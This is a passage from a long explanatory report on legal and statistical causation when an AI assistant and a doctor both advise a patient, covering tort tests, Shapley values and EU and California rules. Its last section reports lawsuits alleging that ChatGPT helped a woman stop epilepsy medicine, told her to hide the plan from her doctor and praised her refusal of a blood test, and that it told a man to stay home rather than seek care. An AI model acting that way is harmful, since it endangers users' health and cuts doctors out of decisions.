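Suppose 1,000 patients, all with doctors who object, decide for themselves whether to consult the assistant. Of the 170 who consult it, 68 stop, and of the 830 who don't, 25 stop. A separate trial has found that 5% of such patients stop without the assistant, so 50 of the 1,000 would have stopped if nobody had consulted it. The 830 account for 25 of those 50, which leaves 25 among the 170. At most 25 of the 68 would therefore have stopped anyway, and the probability of necessity is at least 43/68, or 0.63. The trial alone would have given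 a lower limit of 0.80, because it doesn't account for how inclined the patients who consult the assistant already were to stop.

The correction can also go the other way. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a painkiller in which 16 of every 1,000 trial participants die with the drug and 14 without it. The manufacturer argues that the drug hardly matters, and the trial's ratio suggests a probability of only 0.125 that the drug caused a given user's death. But among people who choose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users die. The trial's rate implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug, and 28 non-users died anyway. Both users who died would therefore have survived without the drug, so the probability of necessity is 1. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, which are possible because terminally ill patients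 avoid the drug.

Combining the data also partly tests the no-prevention assumption. If the advice never deters anyone from stopping, the share who stop when everybody chooses freely must lie between the trial's two rates. In the example, that share is 9.3% and the trial's rates are 5% and 25%, which is consistent with the assumption but doesn't prove it. A share outside that range would mean either that the advice deters some people or that the trial recruited a different kind of patient.

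### Is excess risk a probability of causation?

Lawyers and epidemiologists often treat the lower limit as the answer itself. Schachtman Law's *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)*, a post on a lawyer's blog, explains the reasoning with an urn. If we expect 100 cases of a disease and observe 200, 100 are excess. If we draw one of the 200 from the urn at random, the probability that the exposure caused it is one half.

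*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) shows that the number of excess cases doesn't determine how many cases an exposure contributed to. In its hypothetical example, soldiers are exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, and 24 develop leukemia within 20 years. Only 18 would have done so without the exposure, so the excess is 6 out of 24, or 25%. The radiation may have caused six extra leukemias and had no effect on the other 18 soldiers. But it could also have made every case arrive five years early, so that all 24 soldiers lost healthy years and the six excess cases would otherwise have appeared after the 20 years were up. The exposure played a part in 25% of cases under the first explanation and 100% under the second, though the totals are the same.

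Advice can also make a decision happen sooner. Suppose the trial counts patients who stop within six months, and the doctor favors stopping, so that 60% stop without the assistant and 75% with it. If the assistant leads all 75 of every 100 patients to stop a month sooner, it has affected all 75, although 60 would have stopped within the six months anyway. The upper limit of 0.53 still applies to the share of those 75 who would not have stopped within six months without the assistant, but not to the share who stopped at a different time because of it.

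Which question matters depends on the harm. If the patient had a stroke in the third week without the medicine, a month's delay might have prevented it, or at least given the doctor time to intervene. If the harm builds up over years, a month makes little difference. Greenland and Robins therefore recommend measuring the time lost when timing matters. Researchers can estimate the average delay from a good comparison group, but they need strong assumptions about how the exposure works to calculate the time lost by people who fell ill at a particular age.

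Schachtman Law's *Contra Parascandola’s Reduction of Specific Causation to Risk* replies that the argument "proves too much" to help plaintiffs who rely on evidence of increased risk. This reply has some force, because if the same 24 cases fit both 25% and 100%, they cannot show that the true figure is above one half. But they also cannot show that it is below one half, though people who treat the excess as the probability of causation often conclude that it is. Dawid and Musio similarly point out that a risk ratio above 2 implies a probability of necessity above one half, but a ratio below 2 does not imply a probability below one half.

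A more basic objection is that the answer, as with any causal effect, depends on what would have replaced the advice. Dawid and Musio ask whether a woman who took 80 mg of Lipitor for three years should be compared with herself on no drug, on 40 mg, or on 80 mg for two years. They conclude that researchers can reduce this arbitrariness but can't in general eliminate it. The manufacturer in Tian and Pearl's lawsuit example goes further and calls the whole question metaphysical. Tian and Pearl's calculation is a good reply, since data can rule out some answers even when they can't identify a single one, but it requires someone to choose the comparison first.

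### When either adviser would have been enough

Suppose a patient would have stopped a treatment if either the assistant or the doctor advised it, and both did. The decision is overdetermined, because neither adviser was necessary but the patient would have continued if neither had given advice. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) gives the classic legal example of two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it.

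The averages show that this must happen to some patients when the advisers agree. Of every 100 patients, 20 stop with no advice, 50 with the assistant's advice alone, 60 with the doctor's alone and 75 with both. If advice to stop never deters anyone from stopping, there are several ways to divide up the 75. The table shows the two extremes.

| What it takes for the patient to stop | Fewest overdetermined | Most overdetermined |
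|---|---|---|
| No advice at all | 20 | 20 |
| The assistant's advice (the doctor's is not enough) | 15 | 0 |
| The doctor's advice (the assistant's is not enough) | 25 | 10 |
| Either one's advice | 15 | 30 |
| Both advisers' advice | 0 | 15 |
| Total who stop | 75 | 75 |

Between 15 and 30 of the 75 decisions are therefore overdetermined, and no trial could narrow that range. The assistant is necessary for exactly 15 patients in both columns. In the first column, those 15 would stop on the assistant's advice alone, but in the second they would stop only on the advice of both advisers.

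*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a measure that gives overdetermining causes some responsibility. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In an election won by 6 to 5, every winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1. For the patient who would have stopped on either adviser's word, only the doctor's advice has to change before the decision depends on the assistant's, and vice versa, so each adviser has a degree of 1/2.

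Usually nobody knows which kind of patient a given patient is. Chockler and Halpern then average the degree of responsibility over the possibilities and call the result the degree of blame. For the 75 patients who stop, the assistant's average is 0.30 in the first column and 0.40 in the second. If there is only one possible culprit and the exposure never prevents the harm, the average equals Tian and Pearl's lower limit. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Once the neighbor has a cold, the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3, so if the cold costs $300, the farmer's share is $100.

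The degree of blame also depends on whose beliefs the probabilities are based on. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient because the patient has high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is zero based on what the doctor believed, but high based on what a blood-pressure test would have shown. With an AI assistant, someone would first have to decide whose knowledge counts, since the developer may never have read the conversation.

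The assistant's score falls from 1 to 1/2 if a doctor gives the same bad advice. This seems odd for a measure of responsibility, because the assistant's words are the same and would have been enough to persuade the patient in either case. The measure also gives a degree of 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the 100 voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. On that reading, the score describes how close the decision came to depending on the assistant, so it makes sense for a second adviser to lower it.

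The answer also depends on how detailed the description is. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. A model that records only who threw gives each of them 1/2. A model that also records whose rock hit the bottle gives Billy 0 and Suzy 1, though Suzy's share falls to 1/2 if we exclude the unlikely case in which Billy throws alone and misses. Suppose the assistant recommends stopping on Monday, the patient throws the pills away, and the doctor sends the same recommendation on Tuesday. A record of who advised what would split responsibility equally, but a record that included dates would give the doctor none.

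Some evidence suggests that the measure matches how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged how responsible individual players were for their group's result in a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgments better than a simple test of whether the result would have changed without the player. A jury might therefore find the scores natural, but the experiments do not show that people's judgments are right.

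### Averaging over both orders

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total among everyone who contributed to it. In the original four-cell table, each adviser's contribution depends on whom we count first. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

assistant: (30 + 20)/2 = +25 points

doctor: (−15 − 25)/2 = −20 points

These add up to the total change of +5 points.

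*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) lists the properties that make the Shapley value an attractive way to divide responsibility. The shares sum to the total, two advisers with identical effects get identical shares, the order in which we count advisers makes no difference, and an adviser who never changes anything gets zero. Game theorists usually add a condition called additivity, which means that an adviser's shares for two separate decisions sum to their share for both taken together. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all of these conditions.

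Sempere prefers the Shapley value to asking what would have happened without each contributor, because the latter can count the same result twice. If a patient stops only when both advisers recommend it, removing either one changes the decision, so each gets full credit. If both recommend it but either recommendation alone would have been enough, neither gets credit. The table compares the methods for a patient who stopped after both advisers recommended it.

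| What it takes for the patient to stop | Was the assistant necessary? | Assistant's Shapley share | Assistant's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice at all | No | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant's advice | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The doctor's advice | No | 0 | 0 |
| Either one's advice | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both advisers' advice | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |

When either adviser alone would have been enough, both methods give the assistant 1/2. Ferey and Dehez argue that a cause can contribute without being necessary. The necessity test considers only what happens when a person is removed from the full group, while the Shapley value also counts what they would have added to every smaller group.

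The Shapley value also has the practical advantage that we need only the four averages to calculate it. When both advisers favor stopping, the assistant's average is 22.5 points however the 75 patients divide up. This is because the assistant gets a share of 1/2 both for patients who needed both advisers and for patients who needed only one of the two. The Shapley value therefore can't distinguish between these patients when it matters which kind came to harm.

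Removing the assistant lowers the chance of stopping by 20 points if the doctor objects and by 30 if there is no doctor, so the 25-point figure also doesn't give the effect of removal in either case. A hospital deciding whether to withdraw a chatbot from patients who all have doctors needs the 20-point figure, because how those patients would behave without doctors is irrelevant to the choice.

The shares are also hard to interpret as responsibility when the advisers disagree. The assistant's share of the 5-point change is 500% and the doctor's is −400%. These figures are correct as accounting, since the doctor prevented most of what the assistant would have caused, but nobody could use them to divide the blame for one patient's decision. The shares also don't reflect the order of events. A doctor whose recommendation arrived after the patient had thrown away the pills would still get half,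 provided the recommendation would have been enough by itself.

Supporters can reply that the Shapley value is a rule for sharing a total fairly, and that other methods should answer the causal question. The total still has to be shared somehow. Greenland and Robins discuss people who developed lung cancer only because they both smoked and worked with asbestos. Each exposure accounts for all of such a person's disease, so the fractions attributed to the two can sum to more than one. If each responsible party paid its fraction, the victims could receive more than they had lost. Greenland and Robins suggest that in these cases one party should pay some proportion and the other the rest. They call choosing that proportion a legal problem rather than a scientific one; the Shapley value sets it at one half.

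## Which legal tests of causation apply when several advisers contributed?

Suppose a patient stops a medicine after hearing from an assistant and a doctor, has a stroke, and sues the company that made the assistant. The court has to decide whether the assistant's advice caused the stroke, and it cannot answer with a range such as 0.20 to 0.53. In a US civil case, the patient normally has to show that the advice more likely than not caused the stroke. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) gives the state's standard wording for juries. Its notes quote a rule that the defendant wins if the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced".

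### What the claimant has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Causation has two parts. The breach must have made a difference, which lawyers call factual causation. The harm must also fall within the limits of liability, which lawyers call proximate cause, legal cause or scope of liability.

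*Doull v. Foster* (Kafker, 2021), a malpractice decision by the highest court in Massachusetts, limits liability to harm within the foreseeable risk that the negligence created. If the patient crashed the car while returning the unused pills to a pharmacy, the advice would be a factual cause of the crash. But the company would probably not be liable for the crash, because the danger of a crash is not what made the advice careless.

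Factual causation can involve several steps. *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (Groban, 2024), a California Supreme Court decision about medical warnings, lists three: whether the product can cause the injury at all, whether it caused this patient's injury, and whether the missing warning led the patient to use it. Suppose the assistant's advice is 80% likely to have made the patient stop treatment, and stopping is 60% likely to have caused the stroke. If the two are independent, the chance that the advice caused the stroke is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. A jury that considered each step separately could find for the patient because each is more than 50% likely, even though the combined probability is below 50%.

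### Would the patient have stopped anyway?

Under the usual test of factual causation, a defendant's wrongful conduct is a but-for cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of US law, adopts this test in a draft from the early 2000s.

The test removes only the wrongful conduct, so the right comparison may be with a careful assistant instead of no assistant. In the invented example, 25% of patients stop when the assistant urges it and the doctor objects, and 5% stop with the doctor alone. Suppose 10% would stop after using a careful assistant that discussed side effects and told them to ask the doctor first. If the bad advice deters nobody from stopping, the probability that the advice was necessary for a patient who stopped is (25 − 10)/25 = 60%, instead of the 80% found by comparing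 with no assistant. The patient's claim would still pass the test, but by a smaller margin.

The doctor's advice matters more. If the comparison is having no assistant, the patient would pass the test when the doctor objected to stopping or when there was no doctor. If the doctor also favored stopping, the trial data alone could not settle the case.

A harm can have any number of but-for causes, as Kafker explained in *Doull*. The jury had found that a nurse practitioner negligently missed a blood clot in Laura Doull's lungs, but that this did not cause her death. A defense expert had testified that the disease was already too advanced for an earlier diagnosis to change the outcome. The family argued that the but-for test doesn't work when several things may have contributed to a death, but Kafker upheld the verdict.

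If a patient stops treatment only because the assistant and the doctor both recommend it, each adviser is a but-for cause. Neither can avoid liability by blaming the other. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) gives juries the same rule for a defendant who blames another person, condition or event.

### California's substantial-factor test

California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's Supreme Court chose this wording in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (Lucas, 1991), a case about a 12-year-old boy who drowned on a trip with a friend's family. The jury had been instructed on "proximate cause", and it found the family negligent but decided that the negligence had not caused the death. The court rejected that instruction because it could lead jurors to focus on whatever was closest to the harm in time or space.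 In an experiment described in the decision, 23% of people misunderstood "proximate cause", and some thought it meant "approximate cause".

This problem could easily arise with advice. A patient might consult the assistant on Monday, see the doctor on Thursday and stop the medicine on Friday. The doctor's advice came closer to the act, but the patient may have already decided on Monday.

Under the current instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. The Judicial Council of California also quotes a decision that even "a very minor force" counts if it does cause harm, so a small influence, such as one sentence from the assistant, could be enough if the patient would otherwise have continued.

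Under California's substantial-factor test, judges usually tell the jury that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The result is then usually the same as under the but-for test, but the California test can also cover cases in which either of two causes would have been enough to cause the harm.

In 2021, Massachusetts abandoned the phrase "substantial factor" in most negligence cases but left open whether to keep it in cases about asbestos and other toxic substances. Kafker argues that the phrase can be too strict, because a necessary cause may seem insubstantial, and too lenient, because jurors may not ask whether the conduct made any difference. The second danger is serious when jurors can read a chat log, because hours of bad advice may look substantial even if the patient had decided to stop before the conversation began.

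### When either adviser would have been enough

The but-for test fails when the AI's advice and the doctor's advice would each have been enough to produce the decision, because the AI company and the doctor can each argue that the decision would have been the same without their advice. Section 27 of the Third Restatement avoids this result by treating each act as a factual cause if it alone would have caused the harm "at the same time" (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2022). In such cases, California judges omit the but-for sentence from the jury instructions.

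Under this rule, advice must come before a decision to count as a cause of it. A doctor who recommended stopping the pills after the patient had already thrown them away did not cause the patient's decision to stop.

Cases with several sufficient causes, which Kafker calls "exceedingly rare", may be much more common when two advisers agree. In the example with a doctor who favors stopping, between 15 and 30 of the 75 patients who stop (20% to 40%) would have done so on either adviser's advice alone.

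The choice of rule therefore makes a large difference. The table shows how many of the 75 decisions count as caused by each adviser, assuming that advice to stop never deters anyone.

| Adviser | But-for test | Also counting cases where either was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 15 (20%) | 30 to 45 (40% to 60%) |
| Doctor | 25 (33%) | 40 to 55 (53% to 73%) |

Under the but-for test, a patient who knew only these averages could not prove a case against either adviser. With the additional rule, the patient could prove that the doctor was a cause, but the evidence against the assistant would still be unclear.

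In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.*, a California appeal court extended the idea to more than two causes. Suppose a patient hears from an assistant, a doctor and a sister, and will stop if any two of them recommend it. If all three do, no single recommendation is necessary or enough on its own. Under *Major*, this is also a case of multiple sufficient causes, so the judge need not give the but-for instruction.

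The patient may also be able to sue both advisers together. Of the 75 patients, 55 would have continued if neither adviser had recommended stopping, so it is 73% likely that the advice of one or both changed the patient's decision. The American Law Institute would require the defendants to disprove causation if both were negligent, the patient sues them both, and nobody can reasonably prove which one caused the harm. That rule applies only to defendants who acted wrongfully, so it does not help a patient whose doctor gave careful advice.

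### Does the advice have to double the risk?

Courts have long had to apply group statistics to individual people in cases about toxic substances. The American Law Institute reports that courts have generally let the jury decide whether a substance caused a particular claimant's illness if studies show that it more than doubles the risk of the disease. At that level of risk, most cases among exposed people are excess, as in the urn example.

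If courts applied this rule to the invented trial, the evidence against the assistant would be sufficient when the doctor objected or when there was no doctor, but not when the doctor agreed, because the ratio is then only 1.25.

The American Law Institute accepts a doubled risk as evidence of causation but considers it usually wrong to require one. The claimant may differ from the people in the study, and ruling out other causes can raise the probability of causation. If a patient wrote to the assistant, "My doctor says stop, but I'm not going to," and then changed their mind during that conversation, the case against the assistant would be much stronger than the ratio of 1.25 suggests. A ratio above 2 can also overstate the case, for instance if the patient had already decided to stop before consulting the assistant.

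A strict requirement would also reject some claims that are more likely than not to be true. Dawid and Musio point out that a ratio below 2 does not rule out such claims.

### When somebody else's act breaks the chain

Advice does harm only through what people do with it, so no adviser could be liable if a free choice always ended the adviser's responsibility. Courts therefore ask whether the choice was a foreseeable result of the negligence. If a patient stops a medicine because the assistant recommended stopping, the assistant made that choice more likely. If the patient instead takes ten times the recommended dose of another drug, the company has a better argument that the patient's choice broke the chain of causation.

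A judge can reject a claim without a jury when the connection between the defendant's conduct and the harm is too weak. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's FaceTime video app crashed into a family's car. The family argued that Apple should have disabled the app for drivers, but a California appeals court held that Apple's design was not a proximate cause of the crash. It is easier to connect harm to an assistant that recommends a dangerous act than to an app that somebody uses at a dangerous time.

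Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that ends other people's liability. Exceptions include cases where the defendant caused a mental condition that made the person unable to resist the impulse, or had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital may. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. That case concerned a failure to prevent a suicide, so it is a weaker guide to cases where an adviser encouraged one.

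A doctor's mistake usually does not break the chain of causation either. If the assistant urges the patient to stop and the doctor carelessly fails to object, the company and the doctor may both be liable. The company's argument is stronger if the doctor learned what the assistant had advised, examined the patient and independently recommended stopping, because the doctor would then have taken over the decision instead of failing to correct it.

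### When a warning has to go through the doctor

Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who use their products. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, they have to warn the doctor instead. This rule, called the learned intermediary doctrine, exists because doctors can judge technical risks and explain them to patients. If the manufacturer gives the doctor an adequate warning and the doctor doesn't pass it on, the patient can sue the doctor but not the manufacturer.

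The 2024 California case was about what happens when a manufacturer fails to warn the doctor. Michelle Himes received electroconvulsive therapy 26 times for severe depression after at least nine drugs had failed. She said the treatment caused permanent brain damage and amnesia, and that her doctors had warned her only of short-term memory loss. The device maker argued that a stronger warning would have made no difference because her doctor would still have recommended the treatment.

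Groban held that this was not enough to defeat her claim. A patient can establish causation by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor still recommended it. Himes would still have to prove that the device injured her and that its maker should have given a stronger warning.

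Under the test, the court keeps the doctor's recommendation fixed and asks how the warning would have changed the patient's decision. Madanay and colleagues made a similar comparison when they added an AI's opinion to a radiologist's unchanged advice. But the court asks what a prudent person would have decided, and an experiment can only measure what actual people do.

Suppose 10% of patients would refuse a treatment if they didn't hear the warning, and 40% would refuse if they did. If the warning never makes anyone more willing to accept, 30 of every 90 patients who accepted without it would have refused with it, so the probability that it would have changed any one of those patients' decisions is only one third. A jury could still decide that a prudent person would have refused, and that finding would apply to every patient in the same position. If it decided the opposite, the 30 patients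 who would have refused would lose.

The court chose this test because injured patients may sincerely but wrongly believe they would have refused. That concern is reasonable, since people are poor at reporting what changed their minds. The jury can still consider the patient's own circumstances. Groban mentions a man with paralyzed legs who depended on his arms and shoulders to move around and so might have refused a shoulder procedure that risked injuring them.

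Boranian (2024), writing on a blog about drug and device law, objects that the decision makes causation easier to prove and will lead to "outright speculation". The jury must imagine both what the doctor would have said and how a patient would have responded. But asking only whether the doctor would have changed the prescription also requires speculation, and it ignores the patient's right to refuse. The decision may not help many patients, because the court thought a prudent person would rarely refuse a last-resort treatment the doctor considered necessary to save their life.

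The rule about warning doctors fits an AI assistant poorly. Nobody needs a prescription to use one, and the doctor may not know what it recommended. If a company warned only doctors, the warning would often reach them too late or not at all. The patient receives the advice directly, so the usual reasons for warning the user apply.

In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a company that advertises a prescription drug directly to consumers may have to warn them as well as their doctors. In 2012, the Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt such an exception to the rule that warning the doctor is enough. The argument for direct warnings is stronger for an assistant than for an advertisement, because a patient who responds to an advertisement still needs a doctor to prescribe the drug. The rule would fit better if a hospital used an AI system that gave its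 conclusions only to doctors.

### How courts divide the damages

Greenland and Robins left as a legal question how two parties should share responsibility for a harm that neither would have caused alone. US courts usually divide responsibility by comparing the parties' fault, rather than by measuring how much each contributed to the result.

The American Law Institute illustrates the difference with a man who smoked and worked with asbestos. The asbestos alone multiplies his risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking alone by 12, and the two together by 60. Without asbestos, his risk would fall from 60 times the baseline to 12, so 80% of it depends on the asbestos. Without smoking, it would fall from 60 to 5, so 92% depends on smoking. These shares add up to 172% and cannot be used to divide the damages. The liable asbestos company pays for the whole harm unless the jury finds that smoking was negligent,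 in which case the jury divides responsibility between the man and the company.

Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the fault for the patient's stroke to the AI company, 30% to the doctor and 20% to the patient. The losses are $60,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $40,000 for pain and suffering. In a state where defendants pay only their own share, the company owes $50,000.

In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses but pay only their own share of losses such as pain. The patient could collect up to $48,000 from the company for economic losses, after a 20% reduction for the patient's own fault, plus $20,000 for pain, for a total of $68,000. The company could then try to recover part of that from the doctor.

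An assistant's marginal influence does not determine its company's share of the fault. A reckless company could receive a large share even if its assistant rarely persuaded anyone, and reasonable precautions could keep the share small for a company whose assistant changed many decisions. When two wrongful acts would each have been enough to cause the harm, a volume of the Third Restatement makes both parties liable for all or part of the damages, according to Sebok in *Damages*.

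### How people judge decisions made with advice

Jurors' decisions about fault may depend on whether an adviser was human. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested this with 633 US adults. Other participants had chosen between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity, some after reading advice from GPT-4 or a person. The 633 adults could then spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the person who had made the choice.

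| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| AI recommended the selfish choice | 4.33 |
| Human recommended the selfish choice | 4.35 |
| AI recommended giving | 6.03 |
| Human recommended giving | 6.21 |

Bad advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from an AI or a person. When the evaluators divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, they gave an AI adviser about 36% and a human adviser about 38%. The difference was statistically significant but small.

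The results suggest that a jury might excuse a patient partly because an assistant gave bad advice, much as it would if a person had given it. But no decision-maker heard from both an AI and a human, so Leib and colleagues did not test how people divide blame between the two. The evaluators also could not punish the advisers, and they saw what the advice recommended but not its arguments. A juror who read a persuasive conversation might judge the assistant more harshly.

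An AI's opinion can also affect how people judge the doctor. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended a standard or nonstandard dose, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision. The analysis included 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians were included because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

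Accepting the AI's advice to give the standard dose made the physician seem more reasonable than rejecting it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting the advice was rated about as reasonable as rejecting it. However, a physician who rejected the advice also gave a different dose, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of accepting the advice from the effect of the dose.

The ratings can be rearranged to compare physicians who gave the same dose. The table shows how much higher the rating was when the AI had recommended that dose than when it had recommended the other dose.

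| Participants | Physician gave the standard dose | Physician gave the nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| German adults | +0.30 | +0.07 |
| German physicians | +0.24 | +0.76 |

For US adults, the AI's agreement made standard and unusual care seem more reasonable by the same amount, so it protected the physician equally in both cases. The increases of 0.07 among German adults and 0.24 among German physicians could be due to chance.

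If jurors think the same way, a doctor who agreed with an AI may face less blame than one who gave identical advice alone, so the company could receive a larger share of the fault. But the hospital had provided the AI in the experiment, and people may be less forgiving of a doctor who went along with an assistant the patient had consulted at home. Tacconelli and colleagues also told participants that the treatment had caused the harm, so their experiment concerns carelessness and does not show how jurors would decide causation.

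### New rules in Europe and California

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. EU countries have until that date to write it into national law, and earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Even a manufacturer that was not negligent can be liable for harm caused by a defect, including medically recognized damage to psychological health.

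It is less clear when bad advice makes an assistant defective. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the earlier rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A company could argue that an assistant's answers are also information, but a patient could reply that the defect is in the software that produces them.

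The directive also makes causation easier to prove in several ways:

- If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
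- If proof remains excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it.

The company can rebut each presumption. In the patient's case, it might present messages showing that the patient had already stopped the medicine, or evidence that the doctor had independently recommended stopping. The directive does not define a causal link, so national courts will still have to decide what happens when either adviser's advice alone would have been enough to cause the harm.

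If a defect in the assistant and a doctor's mistake both caused the harm, the doctor's part does not reduce what the company owes the patient. The company may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor under national law. But a court can reduce the compensation if the patient was also at fault.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's negligence caused an AI system's harmful output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs those claims.

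Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that others were at fault. For example, an AI company could argue that a patient would have stopped taking a medicine on a doctor's advice alone.

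## What have the parties in AI harm cases argued about causation?

Lawyers are now applying the tests of causation to real conversations with chatbots. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case. Most of those facts are still allegations from plaintiffs' complaints.

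### Bowen Wan: advice to keep a plan from the doctor

The clearest conflict between an assistant and a doctor is in the suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Seattle woman with epilepsy. She had taken an anti-seizure medicine for several years. After Amazon told her it was eliminating her job, she worried that problems with her speech and memory would make it hard to find another. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose.

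Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 27, 2026. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for stopping the medicine and later sped it up. It allegedly described her seizures and other symptoms as part of her recovery. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) adds that ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan at an appointment on January 29. She declined a blood test that would have measured the medicine, and ChatGPT praised her decision. She died about two weeks later, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

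If these allegations are true, ChatGPT may have persuaded her to stop and may also have prevented her doctor from objecting. The invented patient example shows how much the second effect could matter. The table assumes that a doctor who doesn't know about the plan has the same effect as no doctor, and that the assistant's advice never deters anyone from stopping.

| What the patient would have done without the assistant | Stop without the assistant | Stop with the assistant and an uninformed doctor | Probability that the assistant was necessary |
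|---|---|---|---|
| Told the doctor, who would have objected | 5% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Kept the plan from the doctor anyway | 20% | 50% | 0.60 |

Suppose an expert also estimates that stopping made sudden death five times as likely, which gives a probability of 0.80 that stopping caused the death. If the two steps are independent, the probability that the assistant caused the death is 0.72 for a patient who would have told the doctor and 0.48 for one who would not. In this example, the claim succeeds only if the patient would have told the doctor.

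Wan's parents would therefore have to show that she hid the plan from her doctor at the appointment, and that the doctor would have done something useful after hearing about it, such as objecting, changing the medicine or supervising a safer reduction. If the doctor would have approved the same plan, hiding it made no difference. The doctor can testify about this, but a doctor who failed to ask whether she was taking her medicine has a reason to claim that they would have stepped in.

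It is harder to establish what Wan would have done without ChatGPT. She had her own reason to reduce the dose and asked for help doing it, so OpenAI could argue that she would have stopped anyway. But according to WPXI, the New York Times found that she asked ChatGPT about concerns with the plan at least 158 times. Somebody who asks that often doesn't seem to have made a firm decision, and a different answer to any of those questions could have changed her mind. ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to doctors and trust them.

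ChatGPT's praise came after she had declined the blood test, so it cannot have caused her refusal, but ChatGPT's earlier advice to keep the plan secret could have.

Her parents must also connect stopping the medicine to her death. The level of the medicine in her blood after death was about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's stated range, and the US drug label warns that stopping abruptly may make seizures more frequent. But sudden unexpected death in epilepsy also happens to people who take their medicine, so a medical expert would have to estimate how much stopping had raised her risk.

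An OpenAI spokesman called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. OpenAI retired that model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about a day after she died. Its retirement affects the danger to future users but doesn't help explain why Wan died.

### A pastor who stayed at home

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT kept him from seeing a doctor at all. Tech Justice Law, a legal group representing him, filed the *Winters Complaint* (2026) in July 2026. Winters began having severe dizzy spells on June 4, 2025. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that he had a nervous-system disorder and encouraged him to recover at home in a recliner. On July 13 he nearly died when blood clots blocked arteries in his lungs.

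Sitting still may have caused Winters's clots, or the delay may have kept doctors from finding clots that had already formed. His hospital doctors concluded that the clots had developed because he moved too little, but they also thought a series of smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, the first clots may have formed before ChatGPT advised him to rest. That would weaken the claim that its advice caused them but strengthen the claim that he needed a doctor in June.

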